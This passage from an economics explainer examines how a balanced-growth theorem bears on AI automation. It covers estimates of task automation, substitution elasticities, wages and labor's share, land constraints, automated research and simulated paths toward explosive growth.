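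To separate automation from better machines, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines did. By this measure, firms in private business automated 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. With σ of 0.3, that alone would raise A by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year, which accounts for all of A's measured growth. People therefore improved very little at the tasks they still did. The data already remove the effect of more schooling, which makes this result less surprising. Jones and Tonetti guess, for example, that today's graduate would not be much better than one from 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

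Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labor, but this would have added little to growth if machines had been confined to their old tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, and capital's share would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. Switching a task from a worker to a machine brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the costs are equal. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

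Computers provide some evidence that tasks are complements. Their share of income in private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has increased enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have kept rising.

The automation estimates are much weaker evidence. Jones and Tonetti call this part of their measurement "heroic", and halving the automation rate reduces the minimum gap between machines and labor from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. The estimates of A and B don't depend on the ChatGPT figures or this assumption, so they are considerably more reliable than the explanation of what caused them.

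If the estimates are roughly right, American growth stayed fairly steady because automation proceeded at a fairly steady rate, around 2% of the remaining tasks a year since 1950, with a slight slowdown after 2000. The theorem does not imply that automation will continue at that rate. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that general-purpose AI will break the trend, and predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever tasks growth requires. That forecast depends on rapid progress in robots as well as software. But even a much smaller change would matter. With σ of 0.3, automating 5% of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7% would raise the growth of A from 2.4% to about 7%.

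## What the theorem implies about explosive growth from AI

Growth is explosive if its rate keeps rising, whether or not output becomes infinite at some date. The theorem neither rules out such growth nor implies that it will happen, but it has a definite implication for an economy that no longer needs workers.

### Balanced growth is a premise

The theorem does not rule out explosive growth. It assumes balanced growth and shows that this requires steady progress of one particular kind, so it does not apply if growth accelerates.

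The theorem's premise of steady exponential growth has been false before. Trammell and Korinek point out that growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution and that, over a longer period, steady growth looks like a recent anomaly. They cite a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which population grew in proportion to output for most of human history. More people produced more ideas, which raised output and supported still more people, so population growth kept speeding up.

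In the theorem, capital is any input that the economy can build up out of saved output. Casey and Horii note that labor could count as capital in an economy like Kremer's. A robot that does a worker's whole job is capital by this definition, and so is a running copy of an AI model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, proposes adding "digital workers" to growth models as a separate input that accumulates through investment. That might describe AI better, but in the theorem digital workers would only add to the capital stock, K.

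### Better AI while some tasks need people

In the task models, progress in AI need not end balanced growth, even if AI is capital. As long as tasks are complements and people still do some of them, automation raises A and lowers B, and better machines can offset the fall in B.

In this situation even spectacular AI can have modest effects. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share h of total costs, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by the factor

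(1/(1 − h))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of the economy, and automating all of it would raise output by just under 20% if σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

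These small numbers depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, automating cognitive work would more than triple output. The gains are also one-time, with the set of automated tasks held fixed. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks growth may well accelerate as that set expands, but expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the essential tasks that hold back everything else.

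Suppose machines eventually do 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity but can never do the rest, which might include running a kindergarten classroom or calming a confused patient. With σ of 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level. After that, it can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining 5%. Growth is then balanced and labor-augmenting, as the theorem requires, and probably slower than today's.

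### When machines can do everything

If machines can do every task, output is Y = BK, with no labor term for technical progress to multiply. Casey and Horii note that such an economy can have balanced growth only if B is constant. On a balanced path the ratio of output to capital is constant, and here that ratio is B. So if machines keep improving and no other scarce input remains, growth under full automation can't be balanced.

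For example, suppose the economy saves 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and B is 0.5. Capital grows at 20% × 0.5 − 5%, or 5% a year. If B stays at 0.5, output also grows at 5% and the path is balanced. If B instead rises by 2% a year, output growth starts at 7%. After 35 years B has doubled, so capital grows at 15% a year and output at about 17%. After another 35 years, output grows at about 37%.

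Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

People might save less as they got richer, which would slow the process. Trammell and Korinek show that this would not stop it under standard assumptions about saving, because the return on capital rises along with B. Growth stops accelerating only if people become much less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

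Explosive growth also doesn't require full automation. In Trammell and Korinek's survey (revised September 2025), the important threshold is when capital becomes a gross substitute for labor. Today the two are complements, or at best on the borderline, and growth depends on labor-augmenting progress of about 2% a year. Once σ is above one, capital accumulation can drive growth by itself, and research shifts toward raising B, as in Acemoglu's model.

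The economy could cross this threshold without a sudden leap in technology. If a machine that can do any job can be built at some high but fixed price, it will eventually become cheaper than a worker, because wages keep rising on a balanced path. The rising wages that balanced growth produces could therefore end it, though we can't predict when from this argument.

### Labor's share and wages

When machines and workers are perfect substitutes, output is Y = BK + AL and labor's share is AL/(BK + AL). If BK and AL start equal and BK grows 10 percentage points faster each year, labor's share falls from 50% to about 12% in 20 years. If BK keeps growing faster, the share tends to zero, as it also does when machines and workers are imperfect substitutes with an elasticity of substitution above one.

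The effect on wages is much less certain, because labor's share of output can shrink while the total paid to workers grows. With perfect substitution and no change in how firms use equipment, the wage is A, which may stagnate or keep growing slowly. If σ is above one but finite, workers remain slightly complementary to machines, and wages rise quickly with output.

Wages can also fall. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, firms can put capital into robots that work alone or into equipment for human workers. As robots improve, firms shift capital from equipment to robots, and each worker produces less. If capital's share in the human sector is one third, wages rise only if labor-augmenting technology in that sector improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

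Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied the transition in a 2024 paper. They fitted a task model to American data and let the automated share of tasks reach 100% at a finite date. In the model, wages first rise, then fall and stagnate at a low level. They rise at first because automation is labor-augmenting when tasks are complements. Wages can start falling before automation is complete. If tasks are automated faster than capital accumulates, there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, so people do some of those tasks too and compete directly with machines.

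Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust but not the final wage level. Economists can't observe A directly, and a different calibration that fits today's economy equally well implies a different wage after full automation.

Rapid growth doesn't always lower labor's share of income. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but consumption goods are made from capital and labor with a Cobb-Douglas production function. If capital grows at 15% a year and has an exponent of one third, consumption grows at 5% a year and labor's share of income from making consumption goods stays at two thirds. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in consumption goods to be exactly one. If it were lower, labor would limit the growth of consumption, and if it were higher, labor's share would fall.

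### Land in labor's place

Robots would still need somewhere to stand. Suppose that after full automation output depends on capital and a fixed amount of land, X:

Y = M × K^α × X^(1−α),

where M is general productivity. Long-run growth is the growth rate of M divided by (1 − α), as in Zeira's model. Land earns about 5% of income, so α becomes 0.95. If M grows at 1% a year, output grows at 1%/0.05, or 20%. With capital's share at one third and a constant workforce, the same progress gives 1.5% today.

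Growth at 20% a year is extraordinary but balanced, so the theorem still holds, with land taking the place of labor. The theorem restricts the form of progress but does not limit the rate of growth. Here, the production function can be rewritten so that progress multiplies only land, and the multiplier grows at 20% a year.

The economy would take a very long time to reach that rate. With the same saving and depreciation rates as before, and capital initially worth twice annual output, growth would start just below 6% and rise to about 8% after 35 years and 13% after a century. People living through this transition would see growth keep rising, much as it would in an explosion.

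Land and energy could be a tighter constraint if they are gross complements to capital. Output would then eventually grow only as fast as people found ways to get more from these resources. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is close, because resources earn less than 5% of income and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Aghion and colleagues put more weight on physical limits to particular processes. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room for improvement. If an essential process can't improve much, growth won't explode even if AI greatly improves the others.

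### Automated research

AI could also do the research that improves technology, even if people remained necessary in production. The theorem has little bearing on this route, because it doesn't explain where progress comes from or how fast it is. A common model of research is

growth of A = c × S^λ × A^(−d),

where c is a constant and S is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress, and d measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

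If machines do the research, research effort grows with the capital stock, which grows with output. With a constant workforce, output is roughly proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−d). Growth explodes if λ is larger than d. If d is larger, the extra machines that each advance makes possible can't fully offset the added difficulty of the next one, and growth fades unless population grows.

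When λ exceeds d, this feedback can produce a Type II explosion. For example, if the growth rate of A starts at 2% a year and is proportional to the square root of A, it reaches 4% after 50 years and 20% after 90, and A becomes infinite in year 100.

That calculation leaves out the machines used in production. If σ is below one, output can't exceed a fixed multiple of BK, however large A becomes. Growth therefore has the same kind of ceiling as the 16% limit in the earlier table on automation rates. For growth to explode, research would have to raise B as well, or machines would have to replace workers more easily.

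Trammell and Korinek give a condition for the case in which machines do part of both production and research. With Cobb-Douglas functions for each, growth explodes if

ξ/(1 − α) > d,

where α is capital's exponent in production and ξ is its exponent in research. The division by (1 − α) adds the familiar effect of capital accumulation. Aghion and colleagues had likewise found that a Type II explosion does not require full automation in the Cobb-Douglas case, although their proof contained an error that Trammell later corrected. Tom Davidson and three co-authors, whose work the survey cites, generalize the condition to a model in which better hardware and better software both increase the number of virtual researchers.

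Whether growth explodes therefore depends heavily on the ratio λ/d, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated at about one third for the whole economy. At that value, automating research alone, even all of it, would not make growth explode unless capital's exponent in production were above two thirds. If production were fully automated and land had a 5% share, a ratio above one twentieth would be enough to make growth explode. So the balanced path with land depends on research not speeding up as the economy grows.

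AI research might have better returns than human research. Firms could copy their best AI researcher instead of hiring less able people, and one estimate that removes this decline in ability puts the ratio at about three fifths. Estimates for semiconductors and for software are above one, though they ignore help from other fields. But some experiments must run in sequence, and research may need data that only real economic activity produces. Aghion and colleagues add that rapid successive inventions would give each inventor less time to earn a profit, which weakens the incentive to invent.

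Even with low returns, automated research could cause a temporary burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use had been doubling about every ten months. Such a burst could have permanent effects if it led to the full automation of production.

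### How quickly growth might accelerate

Jones and Tonetti simulate the whole process in the March 2026 version of their paper. In their model, research uses output, new ideas improve machines faster than they improve workers, and firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Whether machines will ever do the last few tasks can't be inferred from the historical data, so they try three assumptions. The outcomes below are for the calibration that continues the trends of American private business.

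| Tasks left to people in the long run | Capital's share | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% | Falls to zero | Falls toward 0.5% |
| A share that shrinks toward zero | Stays near 36% | Rises toward 19% |
| None after a finite date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend.

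The middle row describes a balanced path with very fast growth. On this path, a 1% increase in total output, which funds research, eventually raises output per person by Φ%. If the population grows at rate n, long-run growth per person is Φn/(1 − Φ). Jones and Tonetti's estimates put Φ at 0.95, so 1% population growth gives 19% growth per person. If Φ were 0.8, growth per person would be 4%, and if Φ were above one, growth would explode. The data are not precise enough to distinguish between these values of Φ, so the 19% is much less informative than the slow start.

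Their faster calibration assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which makes Φ about two. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A newer version of this scenario, in Jones's slides from May 2026, has growth reaching 13%.

Coey objects that the model contains little that is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks. But firms would have strong incentives to direct research at the bottlenecks, and AI could speed up its own improvement separately from other technology. AI may also change the returns to research, which economists estimate from past data. These objections are reasonable, and the March version still has only one stock of ideas. But Coey doesn't build an alternative model, so it is hard to know how much faster growth would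 be.

Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% growth by 2040, arguing that σ no longer matters once robots can do general work, because the remaining weak links won't be human labor. The economics is correct, so the main disagreement is about when capable robots will arrive. Jones cites self-driving cars as an example of gradual change, because more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005.

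Such robots would not be enough by themselves for 30% growth. With 20% saving and 5% depreciation, capital growth of 30% requires B to be 1.75, so the capital stock would have to produce output equal to its own value in about seven months. American capital, with the help of workers, now takes almost three years. Robots could be far more productive than today's capital, and a richer economy could save more. But anyone who forecasts 30% growth has to explain how quickly robots can build more robots, as well as when they will arrive.
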